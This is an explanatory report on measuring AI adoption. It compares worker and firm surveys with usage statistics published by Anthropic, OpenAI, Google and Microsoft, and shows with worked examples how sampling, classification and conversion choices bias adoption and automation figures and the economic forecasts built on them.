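# Measuring AI adoption from platform usage data, and how its biases affect forecasts

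## What a measure of AI adoption has to capture

AI adoption is the spread of artificial intelligence tools among people and organisations. Economists first measured it by surveying workers and firms, as they had done for computers. Since 2025, they have also had published statistics from OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Microsoft, computed from what people type into their chatbots. A platform log is the record an AI product keeps of its users' conversations or requests. A usage index is a published set of statistics computed from such logs or from device records. Forecasters now use these indices in estimating how fast AI is spreading and how it will affect jobs and output.

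Estimates of how many people use AI at work can differ and all be right, because the question leaves open whom to count, over what period, what qualifies as use, and in what unit. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker reports that in August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the share at 45.2% for the second quarter of 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) puts it at 55% for March.

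A statistic's target population is the group it is meant to describe. Gallup's target population is adults of any age who work for an organisation. The 45.2% figure covers employed people aged 18 to 64. It comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a quarterly US online survey of about 5,000 adults modelled on the government's labour force survey.

The period a survey asks about matters more. Of the 55% of workers in the Census Bureau's figure, three in ten had not used AI at work in the previous week, so under 40% of workers had used it that week. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a similar gap in another survey of workers, where 51.8% had ever used generative AI for their job and 37.4% had used it in the past week.

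Surveys also define AI differently. The RPS asks about generative AI and names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, while the Census Bureau's examples included machine learning and voice recognition. The European survey behind *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) asks about AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", which could include software other than chatbots. Workers can also report only the AI they notice, and they may overlook a spelling or drafting aid built into office software. For this reason, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) treat their estimates in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* as a lower bound.

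Adoption by firms is even harder to measure. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag collected estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 that ranged from 9% to 78%. The highest comes from a survey of executives that counted robotics and autonomous vehicles as AI. The lowest comes from a Census Bureau question about the use of AI in producing goods and services. When the Bureau broadened that question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, its figure rose from 10% to 17%.

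Even with the wording fixed, a share of firms is a poor guide to a share of workers. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the summary of an American Economic Association working session, reports that 4.8% of US businesses used AI in 2021, but 44.2% of those with 25,000 or more employees did. Because large firms employ so many people, the 4.8% figure badly understates the share of people who worked somewhere that used AI.

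### Whether, how often, for what, and with what result

Most disputes about adoption figures come from confusing four things: whether a person or firm uses AI at all, how often, for which tasks, and with what result.

Whether a business uses AI is the easiest question to ask about adoption, but also the quickest to become uninformative. The economists at the AEA session expected that all businesses might soon answer yes, including both firms that had rebuilt their operations around AI and firms whose search engine now returns AI summaries. Internet adoption is a precedent. By the end of 2000, 89% of businesses with at least 100 employees used the internet for basics such as email, but only 13% used it for anything more advanced, such as selling online.

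How often people use AI can change independently of how many people use it. In the RPS, the share of workers using generative AI has risen since late 2024, while the weekly hours of the average work user have stayed flat, so growth so far has come more from new users than from heavier use. Intensity of use also varies within a firm. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in the workplace, found that early-career staff send many more messages than senior colleagues.

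To measure AI use by task, the RPS researchers show each worker the ten most important activities listed for their occupation, then ask which ones they do and which ones they use AI for. In roughly 15% of occupations, more than 70% of workers use generative AI, but use doesn't reach 70% for any single task, a pattern Bick and colleagues call "widespread but shallow". Among software developers, 78.8% use it somewhere in the job.

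Results are the hardest to observe, and most of the evidence is self-reported. The Census Bureau found that among workers who had used AI in the past week, 31% thought it had saved them one to two hours, 10% thought it had saved no time, and 3% said it had made their work take longer. Usage logs are little help here. Anthropic has records of Claude's use, but its economists interviewed people at 58 companies to learn how staffing was changing. According to Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), those people described reduced hiring but few layoffs. All 58 companies were Claude customers, so the sample probably omits firms that tried AI and gave it up.

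### Adoption rates and usage shares

An adoption rate is the share of a defined group that uses AI in a stated period. A usage share is the share of a platform's recorded use that belongs to one task, occupation or country. Usage shares sum to one and don't measure how many people don't use the platform. Surveys usually produce adoption rates, while platform logs usually produce usage shares, which readers often mistake for adoption rates.

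Suppose a town has 1,000 lawyers and one chatbot. Half the lawyers use it, and each of them has ten legal conversations with it a month. Half is close to the real figure, since Bick and colleagues found that 50.1% of US workers whose job includes researching laws and precedents use generative AI to do it.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers using the chatbot | 500 | 500 | 750 |
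| Legal conversations per month | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| All other conversations per month | 95,000 | 45,000 | 242,500 |
| Adoption rate among lawyers | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Legal usage share | 5% | 10% | 3% |

In summer the students go home and the legal share doubles, although lawyers' use of the tool hasn't changed. In autumn more students use the tool than before the break, so the legal share drops to its lowest point even though the number of lawyers using the tool has grown by half. Someone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that adoption among lawyers rose in summer and fell in autumn.

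Bick and colleagues put the same point in algebra. The number of conversations about a task is the product of three things: the task's share of all work in the economy (ω), the adoption rate among people who do it (a), and the number of conversations it takes to help with it once (n). Comparing the usage shares *c* of two tasks therefore gives

*c*₁ / *c*₂ = (*n*₁ / *n*₂) × (ω₁ / ω₂) × (*a*₁ / *a*₂)

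Only the last bracket represents adoption. Suppose half of the people who debug code and half of those who write business letters use AI for it. If debugging takes twelve conversations and a letter takes one, and letters are three times as common in the economy, the log will contain four times as many conversations about debugging as about letters. To recover adoption rates, an analyst needs outside figures for how common each task is (ω) and how many conversations it takes (n). Surveys and employment statistics provide estimates of ω, but good estimates of n are scarcer.

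### From a conversation to a published figure

When a paralegal asks a chatbot to shorten a clause in a lease, the request goes through eight steps before it contributes to a number in a table, and each step can introduce an error.

A measure of AI adoption first has to capture the use itself. If the paralegal had used a rival chatbot, or an AI feature inside legal software, this company's log would not include it. This would be a failure of coverage, which is the extent to which a data source includes every member of the target population and nobody else.

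The company then records the request and decides which records to include in its statistics. For some figures, OpenAI counts users over 18 who were active in the seven days before the start of the month, according to its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* excludes enterprise accounts, so it does not include the request if the paralegal's firm pays for one. OpenAI says this data probably under-represents business and technical use.

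Platforms also differ in how they sample usage. OpenAI samples 100,000 messages a month, according to its *Data dictionary*. Anthropic used to base each report on seven days of conversations but now samples continuously, according to its *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026). A short sample can fall on unrepresentative days. Personal use rises from around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and on April 14, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

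Software then removes personal details. In the OpenAI research described in UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, it does this before any classification. Removing these details can delete the name or job title that would have identified the request as legal work.

A language model labels what is left. It may classify the lease clause as editing when the work was legal drafting.

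Analysts group the labelled conversations by topic, task or place. Anthropic's early system, described in *Clio* (2024), turns a short description of each conversation into a list of numbers, groups conversations with similar numbers, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy from broad to narrow. When analysts assign an occupation, they choose the one that normally does the task, which may not be the user's own. For example, managers were 23% of the Claude users who answered Anthropic's survey, but management work was 4% of sessions.

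The company withholds figures based on too few users, or adds random noise to them, before releasing the data. A small state or rare occupation can then disappear from the data, or appear to change, for reasons unrelated to AI use.

The final table usually shows percentages without totals, so a reader may mistake a rising share for rising use. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error but none of the other errors in this process.

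### Occupations, tasks and exposure scores

To draw conclusions about jobs from AI conversations, an analyst has to link the conversations to the labour market, and nearly everyone in this field does so with O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and the tasks each involves. O*NET covers around 800 occupations, according to Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). It also sorts work into levels of detail, from 2,040 detailed activities through 332 intermediate ones to 9 very broad ones, and a finding at one level can look quite different at another.

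Government statisticians give every occupation a Standard Occupational Classification code, such as 15-1252 for software developers. O*NET and the official employment and wage surveys share these codes, so a researcher can match a conversation to a task, the task to an occupation, and the occupation to its employment and wages. The codes date from 2018, and none refers specifically to AI. At the time of the AEA session, economists did not expect their revision to be finished before 2028.

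An exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or has been observed doing. Researchers commonly start by classifying individual tasks. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reproduces the instructions its researchers gave to a language model, which had to label a task unexposed if AI tools could not halve the time it takes at equal quality. Exposed tasks fall into two classes, those a general chatbot could speed up directly and those that would need extra software built around it. An occupation's score is the proportion of its tasks that are exposed, so a job with four exposed tasks out of ten scores 0.4. Anthropic also computes an observed version, which counts the tasks that already appear in Claude's logs.

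Exposure is a judgement about what is possible, and people may not act on it. Bick and colleagues used a popular set of exposure scores to predict adoption by occupation. The predicted share of receptionists and information clerks using generative AI was 54%, but the actual share was 7.6%. Across occupations, the best of the six scores they tried accounted for about half of the variation in adoption.

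### What forecasters gain from logs, and what they still need

Usage logs are still appealing, in large part because they are available quickly. The Census Bureau's most detailed business survey asked in 2023 about AI use in 2020 to 2022, and the bureau published the results in autumn 2024. OpenAI had figures for September 2026 on its website by October 26.

Logs are also large enough to break down by hour or by narrow task. Dividing a survey of 5,000 adults this way soon leaves too few respondents in each group, and few people would complete a questionnaire that listed two thousand activities. Logs record what people did, so they don't depend on what people noticed and remember, as surveys do.

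What logs lack becomes clear once someone tries to turn them into an economic forecast. In the framework of Bick and colleagues, the gain in an economy's output from AI is the sum, over all tasks, of the task's share of work, its adoption rate, and the productivity gain *g* for those who adopt. If every task takes the same number of conversations, a strong assumption, this simplifies to

gain in output = *a* × Σ *c*ₜ *g*ₜ

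Here *c*ₜ is a task's usage share, which can be calculated from a log, and *a* is the proportion of all work in the economy that AI assists. Suppose the productivity gains, weighted by usage shares, average 25%. Output then rises by 2.5% if AI assists a tenth of all work and by 5% if it assists a fifth, but the log could be identical in both cases. The RPS's 45% isn't a suitable value for *a* either, because it fully counts a worker who uses AI for one task in five, when only about a fifth of that person's work belongs in *a*.

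The gains *g* have to come from experiments or workers' estimates. A forecast also needs future values of all these quantities. Adoption may deepen as people learn or as employers lift restrictions, better models may raise the gains, and the mix of tasks in the economy will shift in response. Causes can also be hard to separate. Goldschlag points out that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be ones people can do from home, so a fall in hiring for those jobs could be due to AI, remote work, or both.

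Anthropic's usage index describes current usage, while its *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, requires users to enter their own assumptions about how capable AI will be and how extensively the economy will use it.

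## What AI companies' conversation logs show

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all published usage indices based on labelled conversations, with the work-related ones matched to O*NET. Much of the disagreement between their results comes from differences in which products they sample, whom they leave out and what they count as one use.

Anthropic began its Economic Index in February 2025 with conversations from Claude.ai, its chat site. Its June 2026 report also covers the API and two agents (products that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Claude Code writes and runs software, and Cowork handles other office work.

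OpenAI's main paper is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by economists inside and outside the company. Since February 2026, OpenAI has also released Signals, a series it updates regularly. The third version, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), came out in October.

Google followed in July 2026 with its Activity, Task, Landscape, and Adoption Study (ATLAS). *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) sampled nearly 15 million interactions with the Gemini app, the Gemini API and AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search.

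Microsoft's data are older. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied conversations from 2024 with the free version of Copilot, in *Working with AI: Measuring the Applicability of Generative AI to Occupations*. (Anthropic's interviews with 58 companies appeared under the same short title.)

| Index | Period | Sample | Unit counted | Products | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | December 2024 to January 2025 | Over 4 million | Conversation | Claude.ai, Free and Pro | API, business plans |
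| Anthropic, June 2026 | Spring 2026 | A slice of every day's use | Conversation, agent session or API request | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code, API | API traffic that doesn't come directly to Anthropic |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | May 2024 to June 2025 | About 1.1 million | One message per conversation | Consumer ChatGPT | Business accounts, under-18s, people who opted out of training |
| Signals | July 2024 to September 2026 | 100,000 a month (version 1.0) | Message | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, under-18s, opt-outs, deleted chats |
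| ATLAS | April 6 to 19, 2026 | 14.65 million, in 550,407 clusters | Conversation or API request, labelled by cluster | Gemini app, AI Mode, free API | Paid API content, Workspace, agentic coding |
| Copilot study | January to September 2024 | 200,000 | Conversation | Free Copilot, US | Business versions of Copilot |

### Design choices that change the results

OpenAI changed how it samples messages between the paper and Signals. For the paper, the researchers drew a sample of conversations and picked one message from each, so a chat of two messages counted as much as a chat of fifty. For Signals, OpenAI draws from all messages with equal probability, so the longer chat counts 25 times as much. OpenAI acknowledged in the method note published with the first release that some shares differ as a result.

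Counting messages rather than conversations probably raises the work share, if ChatGPT resembles Gemini. Iscenko and colleagues found that work conversations had more turns than non-work ones in every region and income group. If 25 of every 100 conversations concern work and contain nine messages each, while the other 75 contain five, work makes up 25% of conversations but 37.5% of messages. The real difference is probably smaller, since work's share was 27% of messages in June 2025 in "How People Use ChatGPT" and around 30% in the first Signals data, although the periods differ.

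To study habits, OpenAI samples users instead. It took 0.1% of accounts created between October 15, 2025 and May 1, 2026, and found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. Only accounts opened by the end of November had existed for six months when the data ended on May 31, so that figure depends on the earliest accounts in the sample.

Excluding some users can raise or lower the measured share of work use. Leaving out teenagers raises it by removing a lot of homework, while leaving out business accounts lowers it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that omitting Codex and the enterprise and education products understates use at work and in education. Signals also omits people who opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their chats. Someone who handles client files has an obvious reason to opt out or delete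 a chat, so these rules may remove more professional than personal use. OpenAI hasn't published the size of any such effect.

The timing of a sample also affects the results. OpenAI weights its messages so that each day of a month counts in proportion to that day's traffic, but this correction makes little difference. Anthropic's move to continuous sampling was a bigger improvement. ATLAS still covers only two weeks in April, which include the US tax deadline, and Iscenko and colleagues warn that tax queries may have raised the ranking of some finance occupations. They also report that the share of non-work conversations about government services and civic obligations was almost twenty times the share of people's time spent on them, presumably partly because people were filing their taxes.

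Anthropic's newer figures include agent sessions, which makes them hard to compare with its older ones. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that does so has a single human prompt. If a writer switched from chat to Claude Code and produced the same number of blog posts, a usage index based on human messages would fall by more than 90%.

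For anyone studying AI use at work, ATLAS has the most important omissions. Google doesn't log the text of paid API requests, so it can count them by country but can't tell what they are for. It has no API text from the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland. ATLAS also leaves out Workspace, Google's office software with over 3 billion users, as well as its enterprise cloud platform and its coding agent, Antigravity. The remaining data comes mostly from individuals using free or personal products, plus developers who use the API without paying.

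Two smaller decisions also affect the ATLAS figures. Google sampled about 5 million interactions from each product and reweighted them to match each product's real traffic. For its work statistics, it counts one API request as one conversation, although software may send hundreds of requests to finish one job. It also drops queries shorter than ten tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). OpenAI's instructions to its classifier give "iPhone 15." as an example of a shopping query, which ATLAS would discard as too short. Short queries like this are mostly personal, so dropping them probably makes Gemini use look slightly more work-related than it is.

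### Work, personal use and the leading tasks

Work accounts for about 13% of conversations in the Gemini app and AI Mode. It accounts for around 30% of messages on consumer ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026). On Claude's chat and Cowork products, 35% of weekday conversations are personal. The other 65% includes some coursework, so work accounts for less than 65%.

Part of this spread comes from definitions. Google counts a task as work only if someone does it as part of a job, which excludes job hunting, interview preparation and study. OpenAI's classifier labels each message by whether it seems likely to be part of work or not. Anthropic sorts conversations into work, personal use and coursework, so a student's essay counts as coursework on Claude but as non-work on ChatGPT.

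The products matter at least as much. AI Mode is part of a search engine, which people use to look things up for themselves. People mainly use the Gemini API by writing software, and Google estimates its work share at 98.8%, though it assumes that all paid use is for work.

Work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of ChatGPT use in the first year of OpenAI's data. These shares follow from figures in OpenAI's paper, cited by the French AI school aivancity, that put non-work messages at 53% in mid-2024 and 73% in June 2025. The number of work messages still rose. The World Economic Forum's *This month in AI* reports that both kinds of message grew continuously, with personal messages growing faster. For work messages to increase despite their falling share, total traffic had to grow by at least 74%, and it grew by much more than that.

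New features also change the shares of messages for different uses. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, multimedia rose to 7.8% of messages and the combined share of all other uses fell, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

The most common uses are ordinary. In OpenAI's paper, practical guidance was the largest category at 28% of messages, and information-seeking was 21%. UNU reports that about one message in ten involved tutoring, and 52% of work messages from people in management and business jobs were for writing. Tomlinson and colleagues found similar uses on Copilot, where people mostly wanted to gather information or write.

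Anthropic now classifies conversations by what Claude produces. In chat and Cowork, explanations are the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work make up about a sixth. In work conversations, documents and reports come first at 20%, followed by explanations at 9% and email drafts at 7%.

The occupations most overrepresented on Gemini, relative to their share of US employment, include financial analysts, market research analysts and software developers. Iscenko and colleagues also sorted tasks by type, using a scheme from labour economics. "Non-routine cognitive" tasks call for judgement or creativity and can't be fully written down as rules, such as designing a product or testing a hypothesis. They make up 65% of work interactions but only 35% of the tasks in O*NET. However, O*NET lists a task that takes up half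 of someone's week in the same way as one that comes up twice a year, so the 35% doesn't show how much of people's working time goes on non-routine tasks.

### How broad and how deep

The two best-known ATLAS results are that AI use appears in 68% of occupations and that, in the median occupation with any use, it covers 21% of tasks.

An occupation counts towards the 68% if at least 50 users worldwide brought its tasks to Gemini. The occupations that pass employ 88% of US workers. This figure includes each occupation's entire workforce, even if the occupation has just enough users to pass, so it shouldn't be read as the share of workers who use AI. Cashiers, for instance, appear in the data at far below their share of employment, but if they pass, all of them count towards the 88%.

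A task counts as covered if at least 25 users brought it to Gemini. About 30% of occupations have at least a quarter of their tasks covered, 11% have at least half and 3% have at least three-quarters. The last group includes software testers and human resources specialists. The 21% median excludes the 29% of occupations in which no task reached 25 users, such as fast food cooks and police patrol officers, so the median across all occupations would be lower.

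These thresholds make the figures depend on sample size. With ten times as many conversations, more tasks would reach 25 users even if nobody had changed what they do. This may have happened in Anthropic's index. In its first paper, 36% of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, and the figure was 49% when a later report pooled data from several editions. Some of that increase could be real growth. The threshold can also overstate adoption, because 25 users worldwide is a tiny fraction of the people doing a task that millions perform.

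So the share of a job that people do with AI could be higher or lower than the 21%. There is stronger evidence for the broader finding that AI use is spread across many occupations but limited within each, because Bick and colleagues reached it independently by asking workers.

### Why measured automation ranges from under 10% to 77%

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use of its API followed an automation pattern. Ten months later, Iscenko and colleagues reported that under 10% of Gemini conversations about non-routine cognitive work attempted to automate a task. Other published figures fall in between.

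| Use | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, non-routine cognitive work | User asks AI to do the core task, or a major part of it, from end to end | Under 10% |
| Gemini, routine cognitive work | Same | Over 25% |
| Claude chat, January 2026 report | User hands over a task with little or no further input | 45% |
| ChatGPT, work messages | User asks for an output, as opposed to information | 56% |
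| Claude API, September 2025 report | User hands over a task with little or no further input | 77% |

Anthropic and Google classify conversations very differently. Anthropic looks at how the user and Claude interact. It counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction and lets Claude carry it out ("translate this document"), or gives one and then asks for corrections (Anthropic's example is asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual). Google looks at how much of the underlying task the user hands over. If someone asks Gemini to verify some transactions, and the O*NET task is preparing tax returns, Google counts the request as partial drafting because most of the tax return remains to be done. Anthropic would probably count the same request as automation, and Google would probably count the email edit as "review and refinement".

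Google's method may also undercount automation. Its classifier reads a summary of a cluster of similar conversations and picks one label for all of them. If users hand over an entire task in 30 of a cluster's 100 conversations and ask for advice in the other 70, the classifier may label all 100 as advice. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster can contain several intents, and they call this classification preliminary. The method could also overcount automation in clusters where most users want the whole task done, but it will tend to miss an intent that is uncommon in nearly every cluster.

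The mix of products affects the automation share even when the definition stays the same. Under Anthropic's definition, the share is 45% in chat and 77% in the API, from reports a few months apart. This difference is expected, since API requests usually come from software. When a program sends invoices to Claude to extract the totals, for example, no person is there to discuss them. If nine-tenths of a company's traffic were chat and one-tenth API, these rates would give 48% automation overall. With the proportions reversed, they would give 74%. ATLAS includes some API traffic, but its classified data leave out the paid requests, which are more likely to come from software that a business depends on.

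Anthropic rates Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions average 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About two-thirds of the gap comes from people delegating more on the same kinds of task, and the rest from people using Claude Code for different outputs. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's stronger models more often, but the gap is still 0.26 points among sessions that use Sonnet. People who already intend to delegate a job may choose Claude Code for that reason, so the gap doesn't prove that the product leads them to delegate. Still, leaving out agentic coding, as ATLAS does, removes some of the most automated use.

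Together, these differences could explain the entire gap between 10% and 77%, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. The cleanest test would be to run both classifiers on the same conversations.

Even a perfect measure of automation would not show which part of the work the AI did. Tomlinson and colleagues labelled each Copilot conversation twice, once for what the user was trying to achieve and once for what Copilot did. For example, someone who asks how to print a document is trying to operate office equipment, while Copilot is teaching them how. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of labels didn't overlap. A system that assigns each conversation to a single task can't record this difference, which matters because AI that teaches people to do a task may affect employment differently from AI that does the task for them.

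### Does ATLAS count against white-collar displacement?

Iscenko and colleagues find no evidence in ATLAS that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale. Their reasons are that AI covers few of the tasks in most occupations and that people mostly use it to help with work they still do themselves. They add that these are early observations and could change as AI improves.

ATLAS's classified data are weak evidence against displacement, because they would look nearly the same if it had begun. Suppose an insurer replaced its claims clerks with software built on Gemini. The software would either send paid API requests, whose text Google doesn't log, or run on Google's enterprise platform, which ATLAS leaves out. The clerks would stop asking Gemini about claims, so the only change in ATLAS would be a small drop in collaborative use by claims clerks.

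ATLAS also covers only one two-week period, so it can't show the trend needed to support a claim about what AI is about to do. Anthropic has published figures over a longer period. The share of Claude conversations in which people work with the AI, instead of handing a task over, fell from 57% in the first report to 52% in January 2026. This slow change fits Google's reading, but the figures come from chat, where automation is less common than in the API.

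Whether users intend to collaborate with AI or to automate a task, as measured in conversation logs, is a poor guide to employment. If AI helps nine people do what ten did before, an employer may hire one fewer person, even if all nine use it collaboratively. Conversely, Iscenko and colleagues point out that automating a task need not eliminate a job, because somebody still has to coordinate the work and do the remaining tasks.

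Some of the paper's results are less comforting. More than a quarter of conversations about routine cognitive work aim at automation, and much clerical work is routine and cognitive. The paper also lists slower entry-level hiring among the questions that ATLAS can do little to answer. Anthropic's interviews with companies suggest that displacement could well show up first in entry-level hiring.

ATLAS is evidence against the narrower claim that office workers were already handing most of their tasks to Google's chatbots in April 2026. Only 3% of occupations showed use in three-quarters of their tasks, even when a task needed just 25 users to count. Testing the larger claim about displacement requires data on paid API use and on employment.

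### From 14% of interactions to 260 million people

Iscenko and colleagues also convert a share of usage into a number of people. Work is about 14% of conversational use, AI Mode has over 1 billion monthly users, and the Gemini app has over 900 million. From these figures, they conclude that work use represents between 135 and 260 million monthly users. The lower figure is close to 14% of AI Mode's users alone, and the upper one is close to 14% of both groups combined. The range therefore seems to reflect only uncertainty about how many people use both products.

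The harder problem is that Google treats a usage share as an adoption rate. Suppose 1,000 users have 50,000 conversations a month, and 7,000 of those conversations, or 14%, are about work. The usage share is 14% whether every user has seven work conversations or 50 heavy users have 140 each, but the adoption rate for work is 100% in the first case and 5% in the second.

In general, let *s* be the work share of conversations, *m* the average number of conversations per user, and *k* the average number of work conversations among people who have any. The proportion of users who use the product for work, *p*, is then

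*p* = *s* × *m* / *k*

Google's conversion sets *p* equal to *s*, which is correct only if *k* equals *m*, meaning that people who use Gemini for work have as many conversations about work as the average user has about everything. If they have half as many, the estimate doubles to between 270 and 520 million, and if they have twice as many, it halves to between about 68 and 130 million. The first case seems more likely, because many people who use a chatbot at work also use it at home and may ask it only a few work questions a month. This is a guess, though, and Google hasn't published *k*.

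Labelling errors add to the uncertainty. Google's classifier correctly separated work from non-work in 93.7% of artificial test conversations, half of which were about work. Most real conversations aren't about work, so even a small error rate means many of them are wrongly labelled as work. If the classifier mislabels work and non-work at the same rate, a measured work share of 14% corresponds to a true share of about 9%, and Google's range falls to roughly 85 to 165 million. If it misses work more often than it mislabels non-work as work, the correction is smaller or reverses.

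Google could probably replace this conversion with a direct count. To protect privacy, its system already counts the distinct users in each cluster and discards any cluster with fewer than ten. A similar calculation could count the users who had at least one work conversation in a month, which would give the adoption rate among Gemini users that the 14% figure can't provide.

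## Estimating adoption from devices, spending and revenue

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI. It bases the estimate on Windows telemetry, which is data that computers automatically send about the programs and sites people use, including visits to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Unlike a chatbot company's own logs, this data covers rival products. Microsoft calls the estimate "AI User Share", but this report calls it an adoption rate because it counts people rather than conversations. Payment records and company revenue can also be used to estimate adoption without reading anyone's conversations.

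### From Windows telemetry to a share of the population

Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give Microsoft's formula as a product of three terms:

AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

For the first term, Microsoft takes Windows users who share diagnostic data and counts those who visited any of 19 AI sites or apps. It drops anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in the month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that the 90 minutes cover all recorded activity and that a single chatbot visit counts as use.

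In countries where unusually few people share their data, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the global average. Suppose 50% of Windows users worldwide share data but only 20% do in one country, and 40% of those who share there use AI, compared with 15% worldwide. The country's own figure gets a weight of 0.4 (20% divided by 50%), so the blended estimate is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 15% = 25%. Misra and colleagues say that most users opt out in parts of Europe, so the method may understate use in the European countries where it is highest.

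For the second term, Microsoft estimates the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person, then rescales the results so that the worst-equipped country gets 0.1 and any country at or above the 90th percentile gets 1. The term therefore isn't literally the share of people who own a computer. If the worst-equipped country had two devices per hundred people, the formula would treat it as though ten in a hundred had one.

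The mobile adjustment starts from the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country, which Microsoft takes from the analytics firm StatCounter. Call this ratio *r*, and call the product of the first two terms *D*, the share of people who use AI on a desktop device. Microsoft estimates mobile users as *rD*, adds the two groups, and subtracts the people it expects to be in both:

AI User Share = *D* + *rD* − (*D* × *rD*)

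Microsoft's country tables list results without the inputs, so this example uses invented ones that match its US figure for early 2026. Suppose 20% of Windows users in the United States use AI and the device term is 0.9. Then *D* is 18%. If the mobile ratio is 0.9, mobile users are 16.2% of the population and the overlap is 2.9%, which gives 18 + 16.2 − 2.9 = 31.3%.

The table shows what happens when the mobile ratio changes by a quarter, for this example and for an invented country where most people go online by phone.

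| | Ratio a quarter lower | Starting ratio | Ratio a quarter higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (*D* = 18%, *r* = 0.9) | 28.0% | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| Phone-first country (*D* = 4%, *r* = 3) | 12.6% | 15.5% | 18.4% |

A change of 3.3 points in the US estimate is more than the country gained between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Depending on its direction, it would also move the United States from 21st place to 18th or out of the top 25. The same proportional error has a larger effect in the phone-first country, where it changes the estimate by almost a fifth.

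The estimate depends even more on how many people use AI on both desktop and mobile. Misra and colleagues assume that desktop and mobile use are statistically independent, so someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone is no more likely than anyone else to use it on a computer. They acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger and expect to overestimate adoption slightly. In the US example, though, independence means that only 18% of mobile users also use AI on a desktop. If half of them did, estimated adoption would fall from 31.3% to 26.1%.

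The estimate also drops abruptly when a country's mobile ratio passes 1.8 times its regional average, because Microsoft then replaces the ratio with that average. If the regional average is 2, a country with a ratio of 3.5 keeps its own ratio, but a country with 3.7 is assigned 2. If *D* is 4% in both, the first country's estimate is 17.4% and the second's is 11.7%, even though people in the second rely slightly more on their phones.

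### Results for 2026, and the change of window

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI, and that the share was above 30% in 26 economies. Microsoft released the second-quarter edition on September 21.

| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
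| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |

The second-quarter figure for the Emirates comes from a September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. The figures for the United States and the Global South come from a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). An American trade publication covered the same edition under the headline *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (MediaPost, 2026). The United States stalled only in rank, staying at 21st, while its adoption rate rose by 1.7 points, faster than the world's.

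Reported global growth slowed from 1.5 points in the first quarter to 1.0 in the second, but the first figure compares a three-month period with a six-month one, because Microsoft had just switched from half-yearly to quarterly reporting. Microsoft defines use as having used a generative AI product "during the reported period", which, taken literally, gives a lower figure for a shorter period. Suppose 14% of people use AI every month and another 6% use it in only one month out of six. A half-yearly figure would count all 20%, while a quarterly figure would count about 17%, so adoption would appear to fall even though nobody had changed their habits.

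Microsoft more likely averages over the period than counts everyone who used AI at any point in it. Misra and colleagues put adoption in China at 15.4% using data pooled from late 2024 onwards, but at 20% using a three-month average after the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in 2025. If the pooled figure had counted every user, it would have been at least as high as the three-month one.

If the figures are averages, the time between them runs from the middle of one period to the middle of the next. The midpoint of the second half of 2025 is the start of October, and the midpoint of the first quarter of 2026 is the middle of February, four and a half months later. A rise of 1.5 points over that time is a third of a point a month, the same pace as in the following quarter, so adoption may not have slowed at all. This is easy to miss because a Microsoft (2026) press release about Switzerland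 labels the 16.3% for the second half of 2025 as the figure for "Q4 2025".

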